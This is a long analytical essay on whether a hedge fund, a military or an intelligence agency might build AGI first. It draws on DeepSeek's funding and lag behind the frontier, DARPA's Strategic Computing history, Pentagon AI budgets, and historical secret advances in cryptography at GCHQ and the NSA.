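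Estimates of how far DeepSeek trails the frontier range from about four to eight months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. (A closed model's owner keeps its weights private, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model such as V4-Pro.) The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put V4-Pro about eight months behind on a broader set of tests. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, attributes much of that gap to three of CAISI's nine benchmarks, one of which is private.

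Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap is eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's own lag must be at least as long, because the comparison uses whichever open model is best. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the top open model on hacking tasks, six to seven months behind the frontier.

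A lag of this size leaves DeepSeek a serious competitor but still behind the leaders. How much half a year would matter depends on whether Good was right about an intelligence explosion.

A shortage of chips is a large part of the problem. "Money has never been the problem for us", Liang said in the 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, and he blamed the American bans on chip shipments. The shortage seems to persist. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* reports that DeepSeek's service failed for about five hours in October 2026, and that some experts blamed a lack of computing power.

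By then DeepSeek needed more money too. It raised more than $7.4 billion in its first funding round, in June 2026, from investors who valued it at more than $50 billion, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Liang, who had owned nearly 90 per cent of the company, put in about $3 billion. Most of the other investors had to invest through a partnership that he manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The round was large for China, but Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* reports that Anthropic had raised $65 billion a month earlier and OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March.

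The one exception to Liang's terms was a Chinese state fund for AI. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* reports that the fund invested directly, with voting rights and no ban on selling its shares. It put in about $150 million, which buys roughly 0.3 per cent of the company at that valuation, so it cannot outvote Liang.

The state probably has more influence in other ways. In January 2025 officials invited Liang to a symposium to give his views on government policy, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. DeepSeek also supports Beijing's aim of doing without American chips and has adapted its models to run on Huawei's.

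ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* discusses leaked minutes, unconfirmed by DeepSeek, of Liang's meeting with investors in July 2026. In them, Liang says that DeepSeek buys Huawei chips mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry, and that the government won't give the company "a cent" if it fails. ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally, given how much power the Communist Party has over a small laboratory.

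### What came from the fund

High-Flyer's money let DeepSeek do research for three years without selling shares. High-Flyer, which had built and run its own clusters, also had GPUs ready from the start and lent DeepSeek engineers. Independence from outside investors may have mattered most, since Liang told Yu that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for the project if he had to.

Finance had much less influence on the design of the models. V3 is a Transformer, the kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models use. DeepSeek's best-known change to it is multi-head latent attention. As a language model works through a text, it stores information about every earlier token, which takes up GPU memory. DeepSeek's method compresses this information to between 5 and 13 per cent of its usual size, which makes the model cheaper to run.

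In his 2024 interview, Liang said the method began with a young researcher who had studied how earlier designs evolved and wanted to try an alternative. A team then spent months getting it to work. Liang described the people behind that generation of models as mostly recent graduates and doctoral students, all from within China.

DeepSeek also trained its models on text, not market prices. American laboratories have accused it of training on their models' answers as well. Nothing public suggests that DeepSeek used High-Flyer's trading models.

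One remark by Liang hints at a deeper connection. He told Yu that High-Flyer had been looking for a single way to model the whole financial market, and had asked whether such methods would apply more broadly. The firm could have learned something useful about general intelligence from research like that, but Liang gave no example of anything DeepSeek learned from it.

### Does DeepSeek confirm the hedge-fund claim?

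DeepSeek arguably makes the 2011 prediction that a hedge fund would build AGI first look better than its critics expected. High-Flyer, a rich quantitative fund with its own computers, produced a serious AGI project when most people were watching the internet giants. Forum writers who ranked the contenders by resources would have placed High-Flyer near the top in China, and for roughly the right reason.

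But the usual argument for hedge funds is that pursuing trading profits will itself lead to AGI, not just fund it. Liang's account is nearly the opposite, since he bought more chips than he thought trading needed and could not name a commercial reason for DeepSeek. To pursue AGI, he had to set up a separate company, hire researchers for it and train models on text, as other AI laboratories do. Elon Musk's fortune from cars and rockets helped to start both OpenAI and xAI, but hardly anyone concludes from this that a carmaker will build AGI.

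DeepSeek is good evidence that a hedge fund's owner can pay for an AI laboratory, but weak evidence that a hedge fund would build AGI by getting better at trading. If DeepSeek built the first AGI, the builder would be the laboratory, not High-Flyer, and Liang would control the AGI to the extent that the Chinese government allowed.

If DeepSeek built artificial general intelligence and published the weights, as it has done with its main models, rival funds could download them the same day and High-Flyer would gain no trading advantage. But Liang could also let High-Flyer use the model to trade before releasing it. That would be Mollick's scenario, and DeepSeek is unusually well placed for it because its founder already has a trading firm. There is no public sign that he has done this with any model.

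### Why no Western fund has done the same

Money is not the obstacle. Jane Street's $6 billion contract with CoreWeave is not much smaller than DeepSeek's whole funding round.

One possible reason is that Jane Street, as Minsky has said, can make use of scale in more and more places. Liang thought he had far more GPUs than trading required, so he gave up little by using the spare ones for something else. Jane Street would have to take any GPUs it used to train a general model away from a very profitable business.

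A Western firm that believes in AGI can also invest in another company's attempt to build it, as Jane Street did with Anthropic. In 2023 a Chinese fund could hardly have invested in the leading American laboratories, and China had no laboratory of the same standing. Liang probably also found it easier to hire. An American fund would have to compete for researchers with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whereas he could recruit from China's best universities before most of the world had heard of DeepSeek.

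Ownership only partly explains why other trading firms have not founded a laboratory like DeepSeek. Most hedge funds manage other people's money, and their clients would object to spending it on research with no commercial purpose. Jane Street has no such clients, but its partners would still have to agree to give up some of their profits.

The rest may depend on what individual owners find interesting. David Shaw, who founded the American hedge fund D. E. Shaw, also used a trading fortune to set up a research laboratory with its own supercomputers, though he built them to simulate how proteins move. But at least two more Chinese quantitative funds, Ubiquant and WizardQuant, have since started work on large AI models, which suggests that conditions in China matter as well as Liang's curiosity.

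## The case for militaries

A military could spend money on AGI for decades without making a profit. Jane Street would lose trading income if it moved its GPUs to general AI, and a commercial laboratory has to keep its customers and investors. A military only has to convince its government that the country would be in danger without AGI.

### Why an army might get there first

Militaries' strongest motive for building AGI is the hope of a decisive advantage, or the fear that a rival will get one. *Singularity Race* (Hopkins, 2022), a thesis for the US Army's staff college, counts five military revolutions in Western history, most recently nuclear weapons, and argues that superintelligence could be the next. Each time, whoever changed first had the advantage until the others copied them. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a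 US Senate subcommittee, warned that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a program so good at finding weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks that it could cripple them in a single first strike.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would give anyone a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that an attacker could never test a first strike in the real world. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. Fearon is probably right about first strikes, but Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that a state might attack a rival because it wrongly believed the rival was close to a decisive AGI weapon. The same mistaken belief could also lead a state to start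 its own AGI project.

Armed forces also have a practical use for machines that can cope with surprises. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for a large research programme, describes a computerised radar that followed aircraft well until the enemy, who owned the same radar, found a way to fool it. Their aircraft approached in groups of four and then split up in four directions. The radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. A person would have seen the trick at once, but engineers at home needed several days to write and send out a correction. Missile defence is harder still, because DARPA expected it to leave people almost no time to make decisions.

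The best example of military patience is ARPANET, the computer network that DARPA began paying for in the 1960s and that grew into the internet. *Computer technology*, a review by John Alic in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how ARPANET and its successors grew slowly for three decades while hardly anyone but their users knew about them. A company would probably have given up. But patience matters most when nobody else will pay, as was roughly the case with AGI in 2011. Now that investors put tens of billions of dollars at a time into AI companies, a military's willingness to wait for results is much less of an advantage.

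Secret data also gives militaries less of an advantage than it seems to. Armed forces have satellite pictures, drone video, sonar recordings and the results of weapons tests, which no company can buy. Such data would help a machine learn to find submarines, but general models learn mostly from ordinary writing, and most of that is public. A model trained on secrets would also have to stay secret, since users can sometimes get a model to repeat its training data. If AGI needs experience of the physical world, military sensors record a great deal of it, but so do the cameras on ordinary cars.

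### DARPA's attempt at machine intelligence

DARPA has already tried to build something close to AGI. From 1983 to 1993 it ran the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to create machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. Roland and Shiman (2002), in their history *Strategic Computing*, put the cost at just over $1 billion.

Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, pictured it as a pyramid. Better ways of making chips would lead to faster computers, which would run more capable AI software, which would make new military machines possible. DARPA chose one machine for each service: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. Much of the software was to be expert systems, in which engineers write down a specialist's knowledge as rules. Kahn hoped for a general-purpose expert system that could take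 on new subjects without a complete rewrite.

The results were mixed. Programs for recognising speech and handling ordinary language met or exceeded their goals, and the Navy got two useful planning systems. DARPA also helped prove that computers could divide a problem among many processors working at once, which is how GPUs train AI models today. But it cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Computer vision and expert systems, which had looked the most promising, were the biggest disappointments. Engineers could write an expert system for a particular job, but they never produced the general one that Kahn wanted.

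Poor management was part of the reason. Kahn thought research was unpredictable and wanted to follow whatever worked. His director, Robert Cooper, had to sell the programme to Congress and the armed services, so he promised specific machines by specific dates. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* credits Cooper's promises with winning the money. Both men left in 1985 without resolving their disagreement. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts in ten years to impose a management scheme. Budget cuts followed in 1986 and 1987, and by the end DARPA was pursuing computing speed instead of machine intelligence.

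DARPA also backed the wrong method. In the late 1980s, some researchers wanted to model computers on the connections between neurons, an idea related to the neural networks behind today's AI. According to Roland and Shiman, this "new connectionism" had some influence on the programme but lost its importance before the programme ended.

Even a perfectly managed programme with the right method would have failed, because the computers were far too slow. In May 1991 an Intel machine that DARPA had paid for set a speed record of 8.6 billion operations a second. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token. For DeepSeek's V3, that comes to:

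- 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 8.6 billion a second ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 12 million years

The failure of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme is only weak evidence that militaries are bad at AI research. Nobody could have achieved machine intelligence in those years, and Japan's civilian Fifth Generation programme, which frightened Congress into supporting Strategic Computing, also failed to do so. Alic thinks it is misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure, since its goals were so varied and some of its benefits might appear late.

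Strategic Computing counts against the idea that armed forces are patient. DARPA kept ARPANET going for years, but it abandoned the goal of machine intelligence within a decade, after budget cuts and repeated changes of leadership. It also left networking out of the programme at first, although it had a better record in networking than in AI. Bowen's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* notes that Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no money.

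### How a military assistant became Siri

DARPA's next large attempt at a thinking assistant reached the public through a company. In 2003 DARPA began a programme called Personalized Assistant that Learns. SRI International, a non-profit research institute in California, led the main project, CALO, which involved about 300 researchers at roughly 25 universities and companies. The researchers wanted a program that could learn how a commander or office worker did things and then help with meetings, messages and documents.

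SRI turned part of this work into a start-up, Siri, in 2007. Private investors paid to make it into a product, which came out as an iPhone app in February 2010. Apple bought the company two months later and built the assistant into its phones in 2011.

Siri was nowhere near AGI, but its history shows why military funding often doesn't produce a military system. DARPA has no laboratories of its own, so it pays universities and companies, and American law generally lets them keep the rights to what they invent. DARPA usually wants industry to adopt the technology, and its 1983 plan already listed this as one of its aims. It could classify a project it thought would decide a war, but it would then lose the private investment and the millions of users that helped improve Siri.

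### What the Pentagon is buying

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The companies were to adapt their models to military work, so these were purchases from frontier laboratories and not an attempt to replace them. The sums are also small for the sellers. One full contract comes to about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its late-2026 rate. (The Pentagon and Anthropic have since fallen out over how the military may use its models.)

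The Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, asked Congress for far more in April 2026. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for AI and autonomous weapons, out of a total request of $1.45 trillion.

| Request | Amount | Could it pay for training a general model? |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and defences against them | $53.6 billion | Hardly any of it |
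| Government-controlled AI computing | $46.0 billion | Some, but the share is not public |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" | $2.4 billion | Unknown, because the details are secret |
| Projects to speed up the use of AI | $0.5 billion | Probably not, since they automate tasks such as maintenance and intelligence reports |

The Pentagon's proposed drone spending has drawn the most attention. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the budget of one little-known office would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a year, about a 240-fold increase. But most of this would buy drones, defences against enemy drones, and supplies. Only $4.5 billion is for the software and connections that let drones work together, and a drone needs a small, fast program more than a general one.

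The $46 billion for computing is the best evidence that the Pentagon might want to train large models itself. The Pentagon wants to replace scattered groups of GPUs with a shared system, much of it government-owned, that would support a "strategic training core". The request doesn't specify the core's size or what it would train. The computers could be used to build a new general model, or only to adapt models that companies had already built.

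If the Pentagon spent a tenth of the $46 billion on the training core, and each GPU cost $50,000 including the building, power and network, it could buy 92,000 GPUs, about 45 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. That would be enough for a serious attempt at a general model, though not necessarily enough to catch the leaders. Anthropic raised more than $46 billion in its May 2026 funding round alone, and MeriTalk describes the Pentagon's sum as covering several years.

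The Pentagon may not get the money. All four requests in the table fall outside the regular defence budget and depend on a reconciliation bill, a special budget law that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports that one $4.2 billion item for AI computing has no regular funding. Novelly (2026), in *‘A terrible risk’*, reported in June that the senators in charge of spending doubted there would be another such bill for defence. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, found senior Republicans still unenthusiastic in July. Lackey works for a company that sells to the government, so he has an interest in more reliable funding, but his account agrees with Novelly's.

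The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, proposed in January 2025 to put a large AGI computing cluster on a military base, with a general in charge. Its memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, said that the United States had no named national AGI programme and that the nearest thing was a $2 billion DARPA campaign from 2018.

*The Soldier's Servant*, a blog post by the commentator Cowan, describes a large commercial data centre that should open in 2027 at Fort Bliss, an Army base in Texas. The Army will take a share of the computing as rent, and the company will be free to sell spare computing to its own customers. On this account, the Army is more like an AI company's landlord than its rival.

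### The weapons laboratories and the Genesis Mission

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the laboratories that design and maintain America's nuclear weapons, are the US government's best-equipped candidates. They belong to the Department of Energy, not the armed forces, and contractors run them with civilian staff. But they do military work, keep secrets well and have some of the world's fastest computers.

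Livermore's El Capitan has 44,544 processors, each about as fast as one of DeepSeek's H800s at the arithmetic used in training. If they worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's did, El Capitan could repeat V3's training in about 63 hours. The main obstacle is that El Capitan is needed for nuclear weapons simulations. The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, and the laboratories now rely on simulations to check that the weapons would still work. El Capitan is also much smaller than the largest commercial systems, such as xAI's first data centre in Memphis, which had about 200,000 GPUs by 2025.

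In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission to speed up science with AI. The department is to connect the computers and data of its 17 national laboratories and use them to train models for research. A model that could plan experiments in physics, chemistry and biology would have some of the abilities people expect of AGI, so the mission could lead to progress toward AGI as well as faster science.

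So far, though, the department has relied heavily on companies. It arranged for Nvidia and Oracle to supply a computer with 100,000 GPUs at Argonne, one of its civilian laboratories, and by the end of 2025 it had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Los Alamos has put OpenAI's models on one of its supercomputers for use in weapons research. Its scientists presumably could have trained a general model, and their use of OpenAI's suggests they didn't think it worth the effort. None of the laboratories has shown a general model that rivals the companies' best.

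### What gets in the way

Government purchasing is slow. After DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, it took eight months to settle the terms of the contract. The Pentagon also has to request money long before it can spend it, while AI companies can change their plans within weeks. Supporters can answer that the Pentagon has faster methods. It signed OpenAI's 2025 contract under special rules for prototypes, which avoid many of the usual requirements. These rules help a military buy AI quickly, but to build AGI it would have to keep making quick decisions for years, as chips and methods changed.

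Pay is harder to fix. The ordinary American civil-service scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and some AI researchers can earn many times that at a company. The weapons laboratories can pay more because contractors employ their staff, but they can't offer shares in a fast-growing company. Some people would accept less money to serve their country. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives, one of them OpenAI's product chief, part-time lieutenant colonels. That gave it good advice, but a frontier laboratory needs hundreds of full-time researchers.

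Many of those researchers would also have trouble getting a security clearance. A large share of the best AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, often in China, and full clearances normally require citizenship. A government could relax this rule if it was frightened enough, as the Manhattan Project did for European refugees, but that would increase the risk of spying, which the rule is meant to reduce.

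The most serious objection is that armed forces usually prefer reliable tools with a narrow purpose. An officer wants a missile that behaves as it did in last month's test, and a general system that devises its own solutions is harder to trust. Alic notes that the services tolerate little research unless they can see how it will improve a major weapon. This pressure made DARPA tie Strategic Computing to particular machines, and it also shows in the 2026 budget, where most of the money for autonomy goes to equipment.

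The reply is that narrow tools will eventually fail in war, as the radar did. Attitudes may already be changing. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told senators in May 2026 that its policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". Even so, an army that wants general intelligence can buy it, and has a reason to build its own only if companies refuse to sell or it can't trust what they sell.

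### China's military

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have the same motive as America's, and Chinese companies would find it harder to refuse them. The PLA also runs its own technical university, the National University of Defense Technology, which built two supercomputers that each ranked as the world's fastest in the 2010s. If any armed force has the skills to train a large model itself, the PLA probably does.

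From what is known, China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) seems mostly to adapt other people's language models. In November 2024 Reuters described papers by Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, who had turned an early version of Meta's Llama into a military assistant called ChatBIT. The Llama model they used had 13 billion parameters, which was small even then. In 2025 Reuters found a dozen or so PLA purchasing notices that mentioned DeepSeek's models. Since these are free to download, the PLA has even less reason than the Pentagon to pay for a replacement.

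The Special Competitive Studies Project names the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence as two Chinese national programmes that openly aim to achieve AGI. Both are civilian research institutes. The PLA could be an early user of whatever they discover, but it would not be the builder.

The PLA reveals little, and it could have a larger model that doesn't appear in any paper or purchasing notice. But it would need many advanced chips to train one, and would have to get them from smugglers, Huawei or companies such as DeepSeek, which are already short of chips.

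### Does any armed force train a frontier model?

There is no public evidence, as of October 2026, that any armed force trains its own frontier model. The US Air Force set up its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, in 2024, but it ran on models others had made. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a chatbot service to its whole workforce, starting with Google's Gemini, and the Air Force retired NIPRGPT at about the same time. Mitre told the senators in 2025 that one difficulty with AGI was that the government wasn't developing it.

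A secret military project is possible, and the $2.4 billion for classified AI work could be paying for something that would surprise outsiders. But people who write for the armed forces don't seem to expect such a project to build AGI first. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article for the Marine Corps University Press, calls AGI the ultimate asymmetric weapon and describes a scenario in which OpenAI builds it and the US government takes control of it the next year.

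## The case for intelligence agencies

Unlike trading firms and armed forces, intelligence agencies have a record of knowing about important discoveries years before the public did. The best examples come from cryptography. People who expect an agency to build AGI first usually reason that the same could happen with AI.

### What an agency would bring

The NSA has the money, mathematicians and computers that the early forum writers looked for in a contender. The cr.yp.to blog's *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (2022) traces the agency's origins to a code-breaking office that the US Army and State Department founded in 1919. The agency could also use general intelligence in its daily work, because it intercepts far more calls and messages, in many languages, than its analysts can review. A machine that understood them as well as a good analyst does would be valuable long before it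 had general intelligence.

An intelligence agency could also train a model on its intercepts. Laboratories can collect public web pages but not private calls or a foreign ministry's internal files, which show how people bargain and run organisations when they think nobody is listening. A model trained on intercepts would have to stay secret, but an agency would want that anyway. However, American law limits what the NSA may do with Americans' messages, and encryption hides the content of much internet traffic.

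Agencies are also good at keeping secrets. Researchers at companies change employers and take ideas with them, whereas agency staff can go to prison for talking. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, made one of the most important discoveries in the history of codes without telling the public. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he explains that most scientists want to be first to publish, but a cryptographer's work is most valuable when opponents know least about it.

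### GCHQ and public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, perhaps by sending a courier. Armed forces had to produce, deliver and guard enormous numbers of keys. Everyone, including Ellis, thought this was unavoidable, because a receiver without any secret information seemed no better able to read a message than an eavesdropper.

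Ellis changed his mind after finding a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its unknown author suggested that the recipient of a telephone call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear the noise, but the recipient could subtract it because he had added it. Ellis saw that this worked without a shared key because the recipient took part in the encryption. In bed one night he wondered whether written messages could be encrypted the same way, and within a few minutes he proved that they could in principle. He set out the proof in an internal report in January 1970.

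Ellis had no practical method, and he considered his number theory too weak to find one. His colleague Clifford Cocks described one in a report dated 20 November 1973. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers and reveals only their product, N. The sender writes the message as a number, raises it to the power N, and sends the remainder after dividing by N. With very small numbers it works like this:

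- The receiver chooses 3 and 5, and reveals N = 15.
- The sender's message is 2. Since 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, he sends 8.
- The receiver uses the two primes to work out that a power of 3 will reverse the process. Since 8³ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 15, she recovers the message.

It is easy to see that 15 is 3 times 5, but nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to factor the product of two primes that are hundreds of digits long. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a related method in January 1974. He later devised a simpler method that lets two people agree on a secret key over an open line, and wrote it up in August 1976.

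By then academics were close behind. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976, and in November they published a key-agreement method almost identical to Williamson's. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the RSA algorithm, of which Cocks's method is a special case. GCHQ began to release its papers only in December 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

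GCHQ was the first to develop public-key cryptography, but it gained little from its lead. In December 1977, four years after Cocks's report, Ellis wrote internally that people were only then considering possible applications. Others were the first to profit from the technology, which now protects most shopping and banking on the internet.

### IBM, the NSA and the Data Encryption Standard

The other precedent is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government adopted in 1977. IBM designed it, with technical advice from the NSA, after a bank asked the company in the early 1970s to protect messages between the bank's cash machines and its central computer. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team, reveals in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that by 1974 the team knew of a powerful attack on ciphers of this kind and had designed DES to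 resist it.

The attack, differential cryptanalysis, uses pairs of messages whose difference the attacker has chosen. DES repeatedly combines parts of the message with parts of the key and looks up the result in tables. DES encrypts both messages in a pair with the same key, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. He therefore knows how two inputs to a table differ without knowing either input.

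When pairs of inputs share a certain difference, some output differences are more likely than others. In Coppersmith's example, 8 of 32 such pairs produce the same output difference, where an even spread would give 2. With enough pairs, an attacker can use these biases to find the key. IBM chose its tables so that this would take well over 100 trillion chosen messages, too many to be practical.

After talks with the NSA, the IBM team kept the method secret because it would also work against many other ciphers, and publishing it would have ended an advantage the United States had over other countries. Outsiders began to rediscover the method in 1988, and one of them published it in 1990.

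| Discovery | Known in secret | Found in public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | about 6 years |
| A practical method using primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | about 3 years |
| Simple key agreement | August 1976, and probably earlier | November 1976 | at least 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 | 1988 to 1990 | 14 to 16 years |

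These leads lasted because few people knew the secrets, the essentials fit into short papers, and hardly any academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s. The owners also didn't have to sell anything that would reveal the secrets. DES is a partial exception, since its tables were public and outsiders worked out several of the rules behind them. But many people suspected that the unexplained design hid a trap door for the government, when the design was meant to strengthen the cipher.

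DES is also weak evidence for the claim about agencies, because the team that knew about the attack worked for IBM. Even if the NSA had found the attack first, it had no lead over IBM by 1974. The case does show that an agency can persuade a company to keep quiet, which may be more relevant to AI than anything the agency discovers itself.

### Is the NSA decades ahead in AI?

In one forum exchange, a participant argued that a secret government AI project would always be ahead of the public, because it could read everyone else's research and publish none of its own. Someone who had worked in cryptography replied that people in that field generally thought the NSA was 20 to 30 years ahead of public research. The first participant asked whether the NSA was equally far ahead in AI, which should have put it close to AGI, and if not, why it had missed the opportunity. The former cryptographer saw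 no reason to think the NSA was ahead in AI, because it mostly recruited pure mathematicians and not the engineers and programmers who build AI.

Another participant in a similar discussion doubted that a 30-year lead existed, even in cryptography, and offered to bet against it at 15 to 1. He thought a lead of three years was plausible across the whole field, and ten in some neglected part of it. The known cases support him, since none reached 20 years. People who believe in a 30-year lead can reply that the best secrets are still secret, and that a leaker is more likely to expose government wrongdoing than an obscure theorem. In *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities* (2013), the security expert Bruce Schneier thought it reasonable to assume that the agency had some mathematical techniques that academics lacked, but he added that people could probably stay ahead of it by using longer keys.

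A lead of decades is much harder to believe in AI than in cryptography. In late 2005, about 19 years before DeepSeek trained V3, the fastest publicly known computer was IBM's BlueGene/L, which performed about 280 trillion operations a second. At that speed, training V3 would have taken more than 370 years. Even if an agency had invented every idea behind V3 by then, it would have lacked the hardware to train the model.

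A lead of three to six years, like GCHQ's, is easier to imagine. But Ellis needed one good idea and no equipment, and his colleagues could check their methods with pencil and paper. An idea for a better language model may look good on paper and still fail in practice, so researchers have to train models to test it. V3's final run alone took about 57 days, after many earlier experiments. An agency could afford a project of that size. But to beat the leading laboratories, it would probably need hundreds of researchers and tens of billions of dollars, along with buildings and power lines that outsiders might notice.

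To get around this, an agency would need a secret idea that makes training far cheaper. Ideas can save a lot, as V3's design did. If a few mathematicians at the NSA had found an even better one, they might need only a modest number of GPUs, and the project would start to resemble GCHQ's.

James Bowery has long promoted data compression as a measure of machine intelligence. In *A Simple Question To Quell "AGI" Hysterics*, an online discussion, he worries that intelligence agencies are far ahead in "data efficient model induction", which means finding the rule behind some data from few examples. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. It would be natural for code-breakers to study such methods, because a coded message looks random until someone finds the rule that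 produced it.

But Bowery's evidence is weak. When he told a colleague about the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress text from Wikipedia, the colleague mentioned cryptography work that may have been classified. Bowery also felt that people attacked him unusually quickly when he promoted the idea in public. Neither observation shows that an agency has a better learning method. Learning from less data also doesn't necessarily take less computing. Solomonoff induction is the extreme case, because no computer can carry it out exactly and good approximations can be very slow.

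### What secret systems have looked like

Sentient is the secret government system that people most often mention as a possible forerunner of AGI. It belongs to the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs America's spy satellites. Futurism's *The Military Secretly Built An “Artificial Brain” Called Sentient* dates its development to 2010. Believers ask what the NRO must have now if it had Sentient in 2012.

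The National Reconnaissance Office's *Sentient Program* (2019), a partly declassified fact sheet, describes a system much narrower than an artificial brain. Sentient combines data from many sensors, looks for unusual or expected activity, and directs satellites to observe it. If one sensor picked up activity at a missile base, for example, the system could have a satellite photograph it without waiting for an analyst. Predicting activity takes some intelligence, but the fact sheet mentions nothing like writing, programming or general reasoning. The NRO has blacked out parts of the sheet and may have improved the system since, so Sentient could do more. Still, people probably connect it with AGI mainly because of its name.

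According to *Wasn't All Magic*, a history of early attempts to automate code-breaking, American code-breakers built some of the world's most sophisticated electronic machines in the Second World War, but the need to break one urgent code after another kept them from creating the general-purpose electronic computer. An intelligence agency today has the same reason to prefer a tool that solves an urgent problem over a more general system.

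Mistakes are also harder to catch when work is secret. In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a back door for wiretaps. The NSA had designed it in a hurry after AT&T announced a telephone scrambler that would have defeated wiretaps. Each chip had to send a 128-bit block from which officials could recover the key, and the chip at the other end would not decrypt anything until it received a valid block.

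Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, studied how the receiving chip recognised a valid block. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) explains that 32 bits of the block identified the sending chip, 80 held the encrypted key, and 16 held a checksum, a number that reveals errors. The receiving chip could test only the checksum. Because a 16-bit number has just 65,536 possible values, a computer could try blocks until the chip accepted one that was useless to the police.

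Blaze found this by experimenting on a sample card that the NSA had given him. NIST (1994), the government's standards agency, insisted in a June reply that the technology met its basic objective, but the government later abandoned Clipper. The chip's cipher was strong, and the NSA may take more care over systems it builds for itself. Even so, an outsider found a simple flaw that the agency's experts had missed or underrated. A secret AGI project would have far more places for such flaws, without outsiders to look for them.

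### What the agencies use now

In 2026 the NSA relies on a company for at least some of its most advanced AI. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* cites an Axios report from April that the agency was using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 organisations because it was so good at hacking. The NSA used it even though its parent department, the Pentagon, was trying to drop Anthropic as a supplier. Britain's intelligence services had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

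By June the NSA was using Mythos to attack foreign networks, according to a Financial Times report that The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarises. Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use. An agency that depends on a company's model can lose access to it. Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency had lost access to a newer version.

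The best evidence against a hidden NSA system may come from a test of the government's computers. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) cites an unnamed official who said that Mythos had found weaknesses in highly secure systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner had said that the model "broke into" almost all the classified systems, but the official cautioned that finding a weakness is not the same as exploiting it. The NSA helps to protect such systems, so if it had a stronger AI of its own, it would presumably have found and fixed these weaknesses already, unless it kept that AI from the people who defend its networks.

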